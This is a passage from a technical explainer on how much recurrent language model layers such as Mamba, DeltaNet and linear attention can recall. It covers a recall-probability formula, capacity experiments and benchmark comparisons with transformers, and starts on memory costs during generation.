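Beyond that number, the keys have to overlap. Two random keys with $N$ entries typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{N}$, or 0.09 for 128 entries, and the overlap is as likely to be negative as positive. Because the signs are random, the overlaps partly cancel, and the noise grows with the square root of the number of pairs rather than in proportion to it, so storing four times as many pairs doubles the noise.

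A language model can tolerate a good deal of this noise because it doesn't need the exact value vector, only the right token. It scores every token in the vocabulary by the dot product of that token's vector with the output, and the highest score wins. If the value vectors are random too, with $D$ entries each, two different values overlap by about $1/\sqrt{D}$. Each unrelated pair then changes a token's score by a product of two small overlaps, about $1/\sqrt{ND}$ in size. Together, the pairs produce noise with a standard deviation of

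$$\sigma \approx \sqrt{\frac{N_f}{ND}}$$

The right token scores about 1 and every other token about 0, each with noise of size $\sigma$. With 500 pairs in a 128 by 128 matrix, $\sigma$ is about 0.17, so the right token usually scores highest, even though the matrix holds nearly four times as many pairs as it could return exactly.

### A formula for the probability of recall

Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, used this argument to predict how often a simplified Mamba layer answers correctly. The right token has to beat the luckiest of all the wrong ones. Among $V$ random scores, where $V$ is the vocabulary size, the largest is typically about $\sqrt{2 \ln V}$ standard deviations above zero. This gives

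$$P(\text{recall}) \approx \Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{ND}{N_f}} - \sqrt{2 \ln V}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a normally distributed quantity is less than $x$ standard deviations above its mean. The first square root is the right token's score in units of the noise ($1/\sigma$), and the second is the score of its strongest rival in the same units.

For a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens, the second square root is 3.72. Recall of 97.7% requires a difference of 2, so the first square root must be 5.72, and $ND/N_f$, the number of state entries per fact, must be about 33. For 50% recall, the layer needs only 14 entries per fact. The vocabulary matters much less than the number of facts. With 32,768 tokens, 97.7% recall requires 43 entries per fact, about 30% more for a vocabulary 32 times as large.

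These figures include only the half of Mamba's state that contributes to the answer. Mamba doubles the width inside the layer, so the full state has $2ND$ entries, or 66 per fact. In the mechanism that Koren and colleagues describe, the other half stores the keys again in place of values, and the layer discards that part of the readout.

The formula also assumes that the number of facts is much larger than $N$ or $D$. With fewer facts, noise also matters from the right value overlapping slightly with the vectors of other tokens, which happens even if no other pair interferes. To account for this noise, Koren and colleagues replace $N_f$ in the formula with $aN_f + N$, where $a = 1$ for a single query. For MQAR, $a$ is about 5/4 because their version of the task fills the gaps between queries with random tokens. Occasionally a key precedes a value in these gaps, and the layer stores an accidental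 pair.

For a single query, a 128 by 128 matrix and a vocabulary of 1,024, the two versions give:

| Pairs stored | Recall, simple formula | Recall, corrected formula | Pairs recalled, corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 249 |
| 500 | 97.7% | 91.7% | 458 |
| 1,000 | 62.7% | 53.5% | 535 |
| 2,000 | 19.5% | 17.1% | 343 |

Recall declines over a wide range of pair counts, without the sharp cutoff seen for perfect copies. Above roughly 850 pairs, each additional pair reduces the total number of correct answers.

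All of this describes typical inputs. To guarantee correct recall on every possible input, $ND$ has to grow with the square of the number of facts, because all the interference could have the same sign. The guarantee that Koren and colleagues prove is very loose at moderate sizes. For 100 facts and 1,024 tokens, it requires keys and values with about 13,500 entries each, although 1,024 entries are enough to give every token a direction perpendicular to all the others.

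### Does a trained Mamba store pairs this way?

Koren and colleagues derived the formula for a simplified layer without gates, nonlinear functions, normalisation or forgetting. The layer consists of linear attention preceded by a two-token convolution, which lets the layer pair each value with the key just before it. A learned matrix compresses each key's vector from $D$ numbers to $N$ before the layer stores the pair, and the same matrix later compresses the query.

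Koren and colleagues compare this to a hash table, a data structure in which a fixed function turns each key into a short code used to store the value and find it again.

To check whether a trained model does this, researchers examined products of weight matrices that stay the same when all the vectors in a layer are rotated, since such a rotation changes the weights but not what the layer computes. In a simplified model trained on MQAR, these products had almost exactly the predicted structure. The current token, as the query, was compared only with stored keys, and the output drew only on stored values. The researchers also reversed the compression of a trained state and recovered a recognisable table of the pairs in the input. When they removed the convolution, recall failed completely.

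Learned vectors also worked better than random ones. In the input A 4 B 3, the 4 comes just before the B, so the layer could store "4 B" as a fact. With random vectors, these accidental pairs double the variance of the noise. The trained model placed keys and values in perpendicular subspaces, which makes such pairs cancel out. By the formula, it needs half as many entries per fact as a model with random vectors.

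To test the formula, Koren and colleagues trained single-layer models with many combinations of $N$ and $D$ on 16 facts and 1,024 tokens. The accuracies fell close to the predicted curve. Mamba with its gates and nonlinear functions restored followed a curve of the same shape, but with about half the interference (the constant $a$ for MQAR was about 5/8 instead of 5/4). They fitted this constant to the results rather than deriving it. They kept only the best of several training runs for each combination, so the results measure what a layer can store if training goes well.

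The formula fit less closely at larger scale. In tests with vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens and inputs of up to 4,000, a larger vocabulary hurt accuracy 1.2 to 1.6 times as much as the formula predicts, measured on the scale where the prediction is a straight line. The formula's constants are also approximate. The largest of 1,024 random scores is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above zero, not 3.72, and that correction alone would reduce the 33 entries per fact to about 27.

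A more serious limitation is that keys in MQAR are unrelated tokens, which a model can easily spread out in different directions. Ordinary text contains many similar keys, such as invoice numbers that differ in one digit, and these interfere more unless the model learns to separate them. Koren and colleagues say it remains to be established whether their formula transfers to language modelling. They did test pretrained Mamba-2 models of 370 million to 2.7 billion parameters on lists of random eight-letter keys with five-digit values. Accuracy fell as the lists grew, and the largest model did best, but the smaller ones didn't rank consistently by size.

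### What extra layers and heads add

Several layers can jointly store the same pairs. Each layer looks up the query with its own compressed keys and adds the result to the vector that passes up through the model. The right value accumulates, while the interference differs from layer to layer and partly cancels. Koren and colleagues prove that a simplified model with $\Lambda$ layers recalls as well as a single layer with keys $\Lambda$ times as long, so the corrected formula still applies, with $\Lambda N$ in place of $N$.

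In experiments on MQAR, one layer with $N = 12$, two with $N = 6$, three with $N = 4$ and four with $N = 3$ all reached about 38%. This trade-off between layers and $N$ holds if every layer devotes its whole state to the same pairs. A language model's layers also have to store other information, so multiplying one layer's capacity by the number of layers gives at best an upper estimate.

The effect of extra heads depends on what the heads share. In simplified Mamba-2 models of fixed width, heads with separate values but common keys and queries, the usual Mamba-2 arrangement, matched a single head on recall. Heads that shared their values did worse, because the model had to compress the values more. Only heads with separate keys, queries and values outperformed a single head. Koren and colleagues attribute this to a larger effective state, though separate heads also require more learned weights.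 They note that the Mamba-2 developers' language-modelling tests had found the same disadvantage for shared values.

### One pair for every 32 numbers

Lindqvist and Orvieto measured recall capacity in models closer to those in current use, with normalisation, nonlinear functions and a short convolution over four tokens. They compared six types of layer:

- plain linear attention
- DeltaNet
- Gated DeltaNet
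- Kimi Delta Attention
- gated linear attention with one forget factor per head
- gated linear attention with one forget factor per row of the state

In the main MQAR comparison, all six models had a width of 64 and four heads, which gives a state of 1,024 numbers. Every model trained for 128 passes over 100,000 MQAR examples, with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens and inputs six times as long as the number of pairs. As the number of pairs increased, the number that the models retrieved correctly levelled off near 32, whereas softmax attention solved every setting. The model types differed more in how fast they learned than in how many pairs they finally retrieved. Those with forget gates took longer to approach the capacity of plain linear attention and DeltaNet.

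When the test was repeated with states of 256 and 4,096 numbers, the capacity of plain linear attention and DeltaNet changed in proportion to state size, to about $S/32$ pairs in each case. With a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, it was about $S/36$.

A larger state usually comes with a wider model and more weights, so either could have caused the improvement. To separate these effects, Lindqvist and Orvieto held the state size $S$ fixed and varied the rest of a linear-attention model. Its width ranged from 32 to 512, its parameters from 0.27 million to 4.4 million, and its number of heads from 1 to 16. They also made the keys up to four times as long as the values, and vice versa. Each model had to learn $S/16$ pairs, twice the expected capacity, and most retrieved about $S/32$. The main exceptions were narrow models with the largest state and some models with few heads and unequal key and value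 lengths. Adding weights without enlarging the state therefore did little to improve recall.

This result differs somewhat from the results on heads in simplified Mamba-2, where sharing made a difference, but the two experiments varied different things. In linear attention every head has its own queries, keys and values, so Lindqvist and Orvieto changed the shape of the state without changing what the heads share.

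The formula for simplified Mamba gives very similar numbers. Multiplying the number of stored pairs by the predicted recall gives the expected number of correct answers. For a state with $S = ND$ entries, this number has a maximum of about $S/32$ for a vocabulary of 8,192 and $S/36$ for 32,768. Some of this agreement is luck, because the formula overstates the strongest rival's score and leaves out the correction for small states, and these errors partly cancel. The formula also predicts only 40% recall for $S/16$ pairs, where the trained models got about half right.

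### Thousands of pairs in one layer

A ratio measured on states of a few thousand numbers might not hold in a language model, so Lindqvist and Orvieto tested it on a single layer the same size as those in their own model. The layer has eight heads, each with a 128 by 128 matrix, for a total of 131,072 numbers. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the $S/36$ ratio predicts that the layer can hold about 3,600 pairs.

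The number of pairs rose gradually during training, up to 4,096 in an input of about 16,000 tokens. DeltaNet retrieved 3,442 of them (84%), and plain linear attention retrieved 3,018 (74%). These counts are 4% and 16% below the prediction, respectively, for a state 32 times as large as any in the experiments used to make that prediction. The proportionality holds up well, at least for models trained only on this task.

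In smaller experiments reported in *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers*, Zhang (2026) also found that the required state size rises with the number of pairs, but much less regularly. The paper is mainly about how much memory different reasoning methods carry from step to step, and uses associative recall as a check. Zhang varied the state dimension $m$ of a gated linear-attention model, whose state size is proportional to $m$, and recorded the smallest $m$ that reached 90% accuracy in each of five training runs.

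| Pairs | Median $m$ needed | Range over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 4 to 16 |
| 16 | 32 | 16 to 64 |
| 24 | 64 | 32 to 128 |

Tripling the number of pairs required eight times the state dimension at the median, a steeper increase than the proportional growth in the other studies. But identical models needed up to four times more state in one run than in another, so the ranges are too wide to establish a growth rate. Zhang found that some runs near the transition succeeded and others failed, and treats this as a problem of training as well as capacity. A softmax control was correct at least 99.9% of the time in every setting. Plain linear attention solved only the 8-pair task, even with the best state dimension. It was among the best models in Lindqvist and Orvieto's tests, so its failure here probably reflects the training setup more than its state's capacity.

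### Copying gives nearly the same ratio

Under teacher forcing, a layer can copy nearly the same number of random tokens as it can recall associations. With a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, Lindqvist and Orvieto found that their six types of layer reproduced about $S/30$ tokens correctly, all within about 6% of plain linear attention. This would be close to the $S/32$ for recall if copying is a series of lookups, in which the preceding tokens serve as the key for the next one. The short convolution can build such a key.

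Lindqvist and Orvieto froze the state after the copy marker, so the layer neither stored the tokens of the copy nor lost any of the original. This favours the models, because a language model in normal use keeps updating its state as it generates text, which adds interference.

The types of layer stayed close together in small models but not in large ones. With 131,072 numbers in the state, and 4,096 random tokens to copy from a vocabulary of 32,000, a single layer gave these results:

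| Model | Forget factors | Tokens copied correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | none | 3,743 (91.4%) |
| DeltaNet | none | 3,701 (90.4%) |
| Gated DeltaNet | one per head | 3,605 (88.0%) |
| Gated linear attention | one per head | 3,428 (83.7%) |
| Gated linear attention | one per row | 2,738 (66.8%) |
| Kimi Delta Attention | one per row | 1,988 (48.5%) |

The two models at the bottom, gated linear attention and Kimi Delta Attention, have the same nominal state size as the others but left much of it unused. Lindqvist and Orvieto inspected their forget factors and found that the rows fell into two sharply separated groups. Most kept nearly everything over the whole input, but 31% of the rows in gated linear attention and 44% in Kimi Delta Attention lost more than half their contents at every step. This left about 89 (70%) and 72 (56%) of the 128 rows in each head with a useful memory.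 The two models copied 73% and 53% as many tokens as plain linear attention, so the loss of rows is about the right size to explain their deficit.

Models with one forget factor per head avoided this problem by learning factors so close to 1 that setting them to exactly 1 made no difference. The update in the row-by-row models would have allowed the same. The comparison uses one training run per model, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but it shows that a more flexible update can reduce recall when training doesn't find good settings.

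Lindqvist and Orvieto compared copying of natural text and random tokens at two model sizes. Natural text was easier to copy at both, and capacity still grew with state size. Without the original passage, the models predicted only 8% and 12% of the tokens correctly, so the predictability of the text doesn't fully explain the copying.

### Why most of the bits go unused

The illustrative model from the first section has 262,144 numbers in each layer's state. At $S/32$, each layer has room for about 8,000 pairs. This is an extrapolation, since the largest layer in the tests had half as many numbers. The larger vocabulary of a real language model would lower the figure to nearer 7,300.

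The same layer has 4.2 million bits of memory at 16 bits per number. A random token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries about 15 bits, so the state would hold about 280,000 tokens if a model could use every bit. The usable capacity is about 35 times smaller.

The lower bound that Koren and colleagues prove for associative recall leaves the same gap open. Their proof follows the logic of the counting bound but allows for errors. If a recurrent model with $b$ bits per number answers a query correctly with probability $1 - \delta$, and half the vocabulary consists of values, its state must satisfy

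$$bS \ge (1 - \delta)\, N_f \log_2 \frac{V}{2} - 1$$

The proof treats the error rate for one query as if it applied to all the answers together. Applying the same argument to each value separately avoids this and weakens the bound by at most about one bit per fact. For a fixed precision, the required state grows in proportion to $N_f \log V$, as in the recall formula. Simplified Mamba achieves this growth rate, and no other recurrent model can improve on it.

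However, the constants differ greatly. With 1,024 tokens, the bound requires about 9 bits per fact, while the recall formula requires 33 numbers, or 528 bits at 16 bits each.

The measured capacities all come to about 0.4 bits per number in the state, out of the 16 bits in each number. With 4,096 possible values, each correct answer carries 12 bits, so a capacity of $S/32$ pairs gives $12/32 \approx 0.38$ bits per number. The larger vocabulary gives $14/36 \approx 0.39$, and copying gives $12/30 = 0.4$. The state holds fewer pairs with the larger vocabulary, but each pair carries more information, so the total hardly changes.

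Most of this loss comes from summation. Each number in the state is a sum of contributions from all the pairs, and a query recovers one pair by taking a weighted sum of many such numbers. At 97.7% recall and 1,024 tokens, the noise from other pairs is about 17% of the signal, while rounding a number to 16 bits changes it by less than half a per cent. Most of the digits therefore add more precision than the readout needs. Storing the state in 32-bit numbers would double the raw memory but leave the predicted number of pairs unchanged, because the recall formula doesn't include precision.

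The formula also shows why the state stores less than one bit per number. Each fact needs $2 \ln V$ numbers for the right token's score to equal that of its strongest competitor, and identifying one token among $V$ takes $\log_2 V$ bits. The state therefore stores $1/(2 \ln 2)$, or about 0.72, bits per number for any vocabulary size. At this ratio the model still gets half its answers wrong, and raising the accuracy takes more numbers per fact.

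The counting bound allows methods that avoid this loss, such as writing each token as an exact binary code into its own few digits of the state and later reading only those digits. Linear attention can't do this because it always writes by adding an outer product and reads by multiplying the whole matrix by a query. The changes to this scheme tested so far have brought moderate gains, well short of a factor of 35. DeltaNet retrieved 14% more pairs than plain linear attention in the 4,096-pair test, and the nonlinear parts of Mamba roughly halved the interference in the fitted curves.

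The summed state still needs far fewer numbers per pair than a transformer's cache. In the example transformer, each layer stores 4,096 numbers per token, so a key-value pair of two tokens takes 8,192 numbers. A linear-attention layer at full capacity uses 32 numbers for the same pair, 256 times fewer. However, at that capacity the layer gets some answers wrong, and a model reaches it only if it has learned to use the whole state for the pairs.

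## How large is the gap in trained models?

Recurrent language models now predict most text about as well as transformers of the same size, but they do much worse when the next token has to come from one particular place hundreds of tokens back. The size of the gap depends heavily on the test. Recurrent models often score slightly higher on standard benchmarks, but they can score nearly 30 points lower on simple questions about a fact stated within the last 2,000 tokens.

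### Models trained only to copy

In 2024, Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of up to 300 letters. They counted only the copied letters in the training loss, so the models were not trained to predict the random input. The transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba to learn to copy 300-letter strings. An LSTM with 40 million parameters, the largest they managed to train, never learned the task, even when scored on individual letters.

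On strings of up to 30 letters, Mamba needed only about ten times as many examples as the transformers, and the LSTM succeeded with about a hundred times as many. The gap in learning speed therefore widened as strings got longer, although even the longest would have filled only a tiny part of Mamba's state.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained every model until it could copy strings of up to 50 letters perfectly, then tested it on strings of up to 1,000. The accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM fell to zero almost as soon as the strings were longer than those in training. The transformers' accuracy fell more slowly, and the rate depended on how they encoded position. Transformers with the common rotary encoding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, did much worse on long strings than those with no positional encoding. The transformer with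 Hard-ALiBi, the fixed-window scheme from the theoretical construction, was almost perfect up to 1,000 letters.

The length test doesn't measure how much a recurrent state can hold. A model trained to copy at most 50 letters has never had to keep a 51st distinct from the rest, so it may fail at 60 even when its state could hold many more. When Lindqvist and Orvieto trained single recurrent layers directly on long inputs, the layers copied thousands of tokens.

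### Pretrained models with similar perplexity

Language models learn from varied text, with no special training in copying. To test whether the gap appears in these models too, Jelassi and colleagues compared two pretrained families, Mamba and the Pythia transformers, in sizes from about 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Both families were trained on the Pile with the same tokenizer.

The standard measure of a language model is its loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the token that actually comes next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30 nats. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The Mamba models generally had slightly lower perplexity than Pythia models of the same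 size, so they were better by this measure.

The Mamba models were much worse than the transformers at copying. In the first test, each prompt contained two copies of a passage from C4, a collection of web text, followed by the first word of a third copy. A completion counted as correct only if it matched the whole passage. The smallest transformer did far better than the largest Mamba, which had about seven times as many parameters. The smallest transformer also beat the largest Mamba on strings of random letters, and a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia transformer copied almost every string perfectly.

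In the phone-book test, the models saw two worked examples and then had to give only one number. Once the book had about 70 entries, the 410-million-parameter transformer was more accurate than the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba.

A third test used SQuAD, a set of questions about paragraphs of text. The two 2.8-billion-parameter models did about equally well on short paragraphs, but Mamba's score fell faster as the paragraphs got longer. This result is less precise than the others because the test used only 50 questions for each range of lengths, compared with 640 prompts per setting in the copying and phone-book tests.

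Newer recurrent layers haven't removed the copying gap. Lindqvist and Orvieto gave pretrained language models of about 340 million parameters a natural passage followed by its repetition, and scored their predictions of the repetition with teacher forcing. On 2,048-token passages, the softmax model predicted 95.4% of the tokens correctly and DeltaNet 56%. On 4,096-token passages, DeltaNet scored about 50%, roughly the same as without the first copy in context. The softmax model fell to 33% at that length because the copy extended beyond the 4,096-token window it had trained on. Fine-tuning on copying raised DeltaNet to 99.8% on the same passages, so its earlier failure came from its ordinary training.

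### Eight billion parameters

Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, tested whether the gap was a weakness of small models or short training. They trained a transformer, a Mamba and a Mamba-2, each with about 8 billion parameters, on the same 1.1 trillion tokens, then trained a second transformer and a second Mamba-2 on 3.5 trillion tokens. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The third column is an average over five tests of common sense and school science, and the last two columns are results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects.

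| Training tokens | Model | Five common tests | MMLU, answer by letter | MMLU, answer by text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 trillion | Transformer | 67.9 | 46.3 | 39.2 |
| 1.1 trillion | Mamba | 68.1 | 28.0 | 39.3 |
| 1.1 trillion | Mamba-2 | 68.6 | 29.2 | 38.2 |
| 3.5 trillion | Transformer | 68.1 | 50.1 | |
| 3.5 trillion | Mamba-2 | 70.6 | 48.7 | |

After 1.1 trillion tokens, both Mamba models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on the usual form of MMLU, in which the model reads four lettered answers and picks a letter. But when Waleffe and colleagues left out the list of choices and compared the probability of each answer's full text, the Mamba models and the transformer did about equally well. The Mamba models had therefore learned about as much as the transformer. Waleffe and colleagues suggest that the Mamba models had trouble linking each answer to its letter, which requires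 a small lookup in the prompt. With 3.5 trillion tokens of training, the gap on the usual form shrank from 17 points to 1.4.

On the phone book task, the transformer answered almost perfectly up to its training length of 4,096 tokens. Both Mamba models began to make mistakes when the input was longer than about 500 tokens, and training Mamba-2 for longer, on 3.5 trillion tokens, didn't help.

Their wrong numbers often had several correct digits in the right places, which Waleffe and colleagues call fuzzy memory. Counting only fully correct numbers misses this partial recall, just as counting only perfect copies misses partly correct ones.

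Waleffe and colleagues also tried naming the person before showing the phone book, so the model had to remember only one number. Accuracy improved, but both Mamba models still started to fail before 4,096 tokens. A single phone number takes up almost none of the state, so the state's size can't explain these remaining errors. The researchers expected fine-tuning on the task to help.

### Five birth years among unrelated text

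The largest recent comparison is in *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2026). Allen-Zhu trained 64 models from scratch with 1.3, 3 or 8 billion parameters, nearly all on 1 trillion tokens. The recurrent models were Mamba-2 and improved versions of gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet. Half of the models, including transformers, had extra short convolutions, which Allen-Zhu calls Canon layers, at several points in each layer.

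The plain 8-billion-parameter transformer averaged 66.9% on 13 standard benchmarks, while the recurrent models of that size averaged between 67.2% and 68.2%. The recurrent models also had lower perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, at 9.20 to 9.47 compared with 9.60 for the plain transformer.

Allen-Zhu then gave the models a very simple recall test. Five sentences each state one person's year of birth, and the model has to give the year for one of the five. Guessing among the five years would be right 20% of the time. The only thing that varies is the amount of unrelated Wikipedia text mixed in between the sentences. The 8-billion-parameter models scored as follows:

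| Unrelated tokens | Transformers | Recurrent models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | at least 99.1% | at least 99.1% |
| 500 | at least 99.5% | 94.9% to 98.2% |
| 2,000 | over 97% | 68.2% at best |
| 4,000 | 94.6% with Canon layers | 50.2% at best |

Smaller recurrent models had trouble at shorter input lengths. With 500 unrelated tokens, the weakest 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 72.5%, and with 2,000 tokens no recurrent model of any size scored above 73.3%. Tests that used cities, college names or full birth dates instead of birth years led to the same conclusion.

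The training setup doesn't explain the gap, since at 1.3 and 3 billion parameters the recurrent models trained on inputs three to four times as long as the transformers' inputs. The transformers also had difficulty near the end of their 4,096-token training window. With 4,000 unrelated tokens, the plain 1.3-billion-parameter transformer scored only 39.8%, still better than any recurrent model of its size. With Canon layers, the same transformer scored 93.1%.

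A model might fail the phone-book test on longer inputs because they contain more entries to store, but the birth-year test has five facts at any length. At 8 billion parameters, each layer's state has about a million numbers, far more than five facts require, so Allen-Zhu rules out capacity as the cause. He attributes the failures to recurrent models learning this skill much more slowly than transformers do. He doesn't rule out that training on ten times as many tokens, or on a better mix of data, would make them reliable within 4,000 tokens.

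The popular needle-in-a-haystack test does not detect this problem. In the test, a model must report a fact, such as a "special magic number", from a sentence hidden in a long text. With 500 tokens of text, every model in the study scored at least 99.4%, and two types of 8-billion-parameter recurrent model scored perfectly on one version with 8,000 tokens, twice their training length. Allen-Zhu points out that the hidden sentence differs sharply from the surrounding text, which gives a model a strong signal to keep it, whereas a birth year in a biography gives no such signal.

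A test can also be too hard to show the gap. When the question required two lookups (finding who was born in the same year as the person named, then that person's year of birth), nearly all the models, with or without attention, scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50%, and they lost most of that advantage when 500 unrelated tokens came in between.

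### Repeated word pairs in ordinary text

Arora and colleagues (2023) used the rare repeated word pairs described in the first section to measure how much poor recall affects the prediction of ordinary text, which test prompts can't show. A model can rarely predict the second token of such a pair from what it has memorised, so the loss on these tokens mainly measures recall. The researchers trained models on 10 billion tokens of the Pile and calculated perplexity separately for these tokens, which made up 6.4% of the total, and for all the others.

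| Model | Parameters | All tokens | Repeated rare pairs | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 125 million | 11.01 | 2.16 | 12.45 |
| Hyena | 158 million | 11.60 | 5.00 | 12.28 |
| RWKV | 169 million | 11.64 | 5.70 | 12.29 |
| H3 | 168 million | 12.06 | 6.75 | 12.60 |

The overall perplexity of RWKV, a recurrent model, was only 0.63 points higher than that of the attention model. On repeated pairs of tokens, the attention model typically gave the right token a probability of about 46%, and RWKV about 18%. RWKV was slightly better on the other tokens.

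To find how much of the overall gap came from these tokens, Arora and colleagues multiplied the difference in loss on the repeated pairs by their share of all tokens, then divided by the overall difference in loss:

$$\text{share of gap} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{pairs}} \times f_{\text{pairs}}}{\Delta_{\text{all}}}$$

For RWKV, the difference on repeated pairs is 0.97 nats, and 6.4% of that is 0.062 nats. That exceeds the overall difference of 0.056 nats, and Arora and colleagues report the repeated pairs' share of the gap as 100%. For H3, the share was 88% at this size and 66% at 360 million parameters. The average share across the models they compared was 82%.

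Larger models had the problem too. A Hyena model with 1.4 billion parameters had a perplexity of 3.43 on the repeated pairs, while an attention model with 70 million parameters had 2.41. But Hyena has no fixed-size state, so the 82% figure describes the efficient models of 2023 as a group, and only part of it applies to recurrent models.

### Where the gap lies in newer models

Lindqvist and Orvieto repeated the analysis in 2026 with recurrent layers in current use. They trained five language models of about 340 million parameters on 15 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, one with softmax attention and one each with the recurrent layers DeltaNet, gated linear attention, Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention. The surrounding layers were the same in all five, and the training texts were 4,096 tokens long.

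They then compared the losses on 16 million tokens of new text. They looked separately at rare tokens, using the same frequency limit as for pairs, and at whether the same token came just before the first and second mentions. A positive number means the recurrent models did worse than softmax attention.

| Type of token | Count | Gap in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tokens | 15,712,918 | −0.02 to +0.04 |
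| End of a repeated rare pair | 273,070 | +0.12 to +0.22 |
| Rare token, first mention | 35,323 | −0.06 to +0.06 |
| Second mention, up to 511 tokens back, same preceding token | 12,472 | +0.13 to +0.24 |
| Second mention, 512 or more tokens back, new preceding token | 3,541 | +0.02 to +0.20 |
| Second mention, 512 or more tokens back, same preceding token | 3,158 | +0.52 to +0.85 |

Recurrent models predict a rare token about as well as the softmax model does the first time the token appears, so they aren't generally weak on rare words. They do worse than the softmax model when the token has appeared before, and the gap is by far the largest when the first mention is distant and the same token precedes both mentions. In those cases, the softmax model typically gives the right token 1.7 to 2.3 times as much probability as the recurrent models do. An attention layer needs the matching preceding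 token for an exact lookup, so the softmax model loses most of its advantage when the preceding token is different.

The gap on repeated pairs also grows with distance. Kimi Delta Attention, the best of the four recurrent models, was 0.07 nats behind when the pair had last appeared within 511 tokens, and 0.33 nats behind when it was further back. For DeltaNet, the gap rose from 0.12 to 0.46 nats.

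The gaps on repeated pairs are much smaller than in 2023, when the three models in the table above were 0.84 to 1.14 nats behind attention. Better recurrent layers probably account for some of the improvement, but the newer models also had about twice as many parameters and were trained on different text. In the 2023 study, the gaps were already smaller, at 0.65 to 0.89 nats, for models of about 360 million parameters.

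### A question or the exact words

Because a matching cue is important, the wording of a test prompt may affect how large the gap appears. Lindqvist and Orvieto tested this with the softmax model and Kimi Delta Attention on documents from five standard datasets. They replaced the answer with random words or digits throughout each document, so that a model could give the new answer only by reading it there. For example, in a document about the film *Labyrinth*, "David Bowie" became "Syrup Check".

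They then prompted the models in two ways. The first was the dataset's usual prompt, here a sentence about who played the Goblin King that stops just before the answer. The second was the four words that preceded the answer in the document, "Goblin King (played by". The table shows how often each model gave the substituted answer, with the datasets in order of typical input length.

| Dataset | Length in tokens | Softmax, usual prompt | Kimi Delta, usual prompt | Softmax, exact words | Kimi Delta, exact words |
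|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 309 | 7.0% | 6.6% | 54.1% | 38.8% |
| TriviaQA | 346 | 16.4% | 14.4% | 73.8% | 60.3% |
| SWDE | 1,302 | 37.0% | 11.2% | 59.0% | 25.3% |
| Natural Questions | 1,832 | 9.0% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 12.1% |
| FDA | 2,271 | 52.0% | 5.7% | 71.2% | 6.7% |

With the usual TriviaQA prompt, the two models are only 2 points apart. When the prompt uses the document's exact words, both do far better, and the gap grows to 13.5 points. The usual prompt hides the difference because both models often fail before they have to recall anything from the document. A model of this size may not connect the question with the right sentence. In 13% to 15% of cases, both models also gave the original answer, which was no longer in the document.

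SWDE and FDA test whether a model can extract details from web pages and from documents about medical products, respectively. Their usual prompts already resemble the wording of the documents, such as a field name followed by a colon, so the softmax model has a large lead with either kind of prompt. The recurrent model falls further behind as the documents get longer. When the prompt uses the exact words, it finds the answer about 80% as often as the softmax model in TriviaQA, and less than a tenth as often in FDA. The datasets differ in subject and layout too, so length may not be the only reason.

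### Why average perplexity hides the gap

Perplexity gives every token equal weight, and very few tokens depend on distant recall. In the 2026 comparison, Kimi Delta Attention was 0.02 nats better than softmax attention on ordinary tokens and 0.12 nats worse on repeated rare pairs. Weighting each difference by its share of the text gives

$$0.983 \times (-0.02) + 0.017 \times 0.12 \approx -0.018 \text{ nats}$$

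Kimi Delta Attention has a small advantage on 98% of the tokens, which outweighs a deficit six times as large on the rest. Its perplexity is therefore about 2% lower than softmax attention's, despite its weaker recall.

The 82% from 2023 no longer describes current models. DeltaNet was 0.04 nats worse on ordinary tokens and 0.18 nats worse on repeated pairs, for an overall gap of about 0.042 nats. By the same calculation, repeated pairs contribute only 0.003 nats of this, or 7%. They make up a smaller share of FineWeb-Edu than of the Pile, and the loss difference on each pair is also smaller than in 2023.

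Only about one token in 5,000 is a distant second mention with a matching preceding token, so even a gap of 0.85 nats on these tokens raises the average loss by less than 0.0002 nats, far too little to notice when comparing perplexities.

The difference can be very large in an application that depends on such tokens. On the unedited benchmarks, Kimi Delta Attention had lower perplexity than the softmax model on both WikiText (25.9 vs. 26.2) and LAMBADA (29.7 vs. 35.1), which tests predicting the last word of a passage. But when asked for details from the FDA documents, it was correct 12.6% of the time, compared with 50.5% for the softmax model.

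## What does better recall cost in memory and speed?

A recurrent model with a larger state can recall more, but it must read and rewrite the whole state for every token it generates. A larger state therefore slows generation and leaves memory for fewer simultaneous requests. A transformer's cache similarly slows generation, because the model reads all of it for each new token. Several recent designs enlarge the recurrent state without adding many learned weights or slowing training much, but they still need the extra memory.

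### Why memory traffic limits generation speed

A graphics processor (GPU) keeps the model's weights, caches and states in a large main memory. Its arithmetic units have only a small amount of fast memory beside them, so the GPU has to move data there before computing with it. To generate one token for one request, the GPU typically reads every weight and uses each one for one multiplication and one addition.

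Generating text for a single request leaves most of the hardware idle. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second but read only 3.35 trillion bytes per second from memory. The chip would need to perform about 295 operations per byte to stay busy, but this task requires only about one.

Servers improve on this by generating tokens for many requests together. The requests share the weights, so the GPU reads each weight once per step for the whole batch. But every request has its own cache, so cache traffic grows with the batch. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model working on long texts, the cache accounts for about 20% of memory traffic with one request and over 90% with 64, according to *HiKV* (2026).

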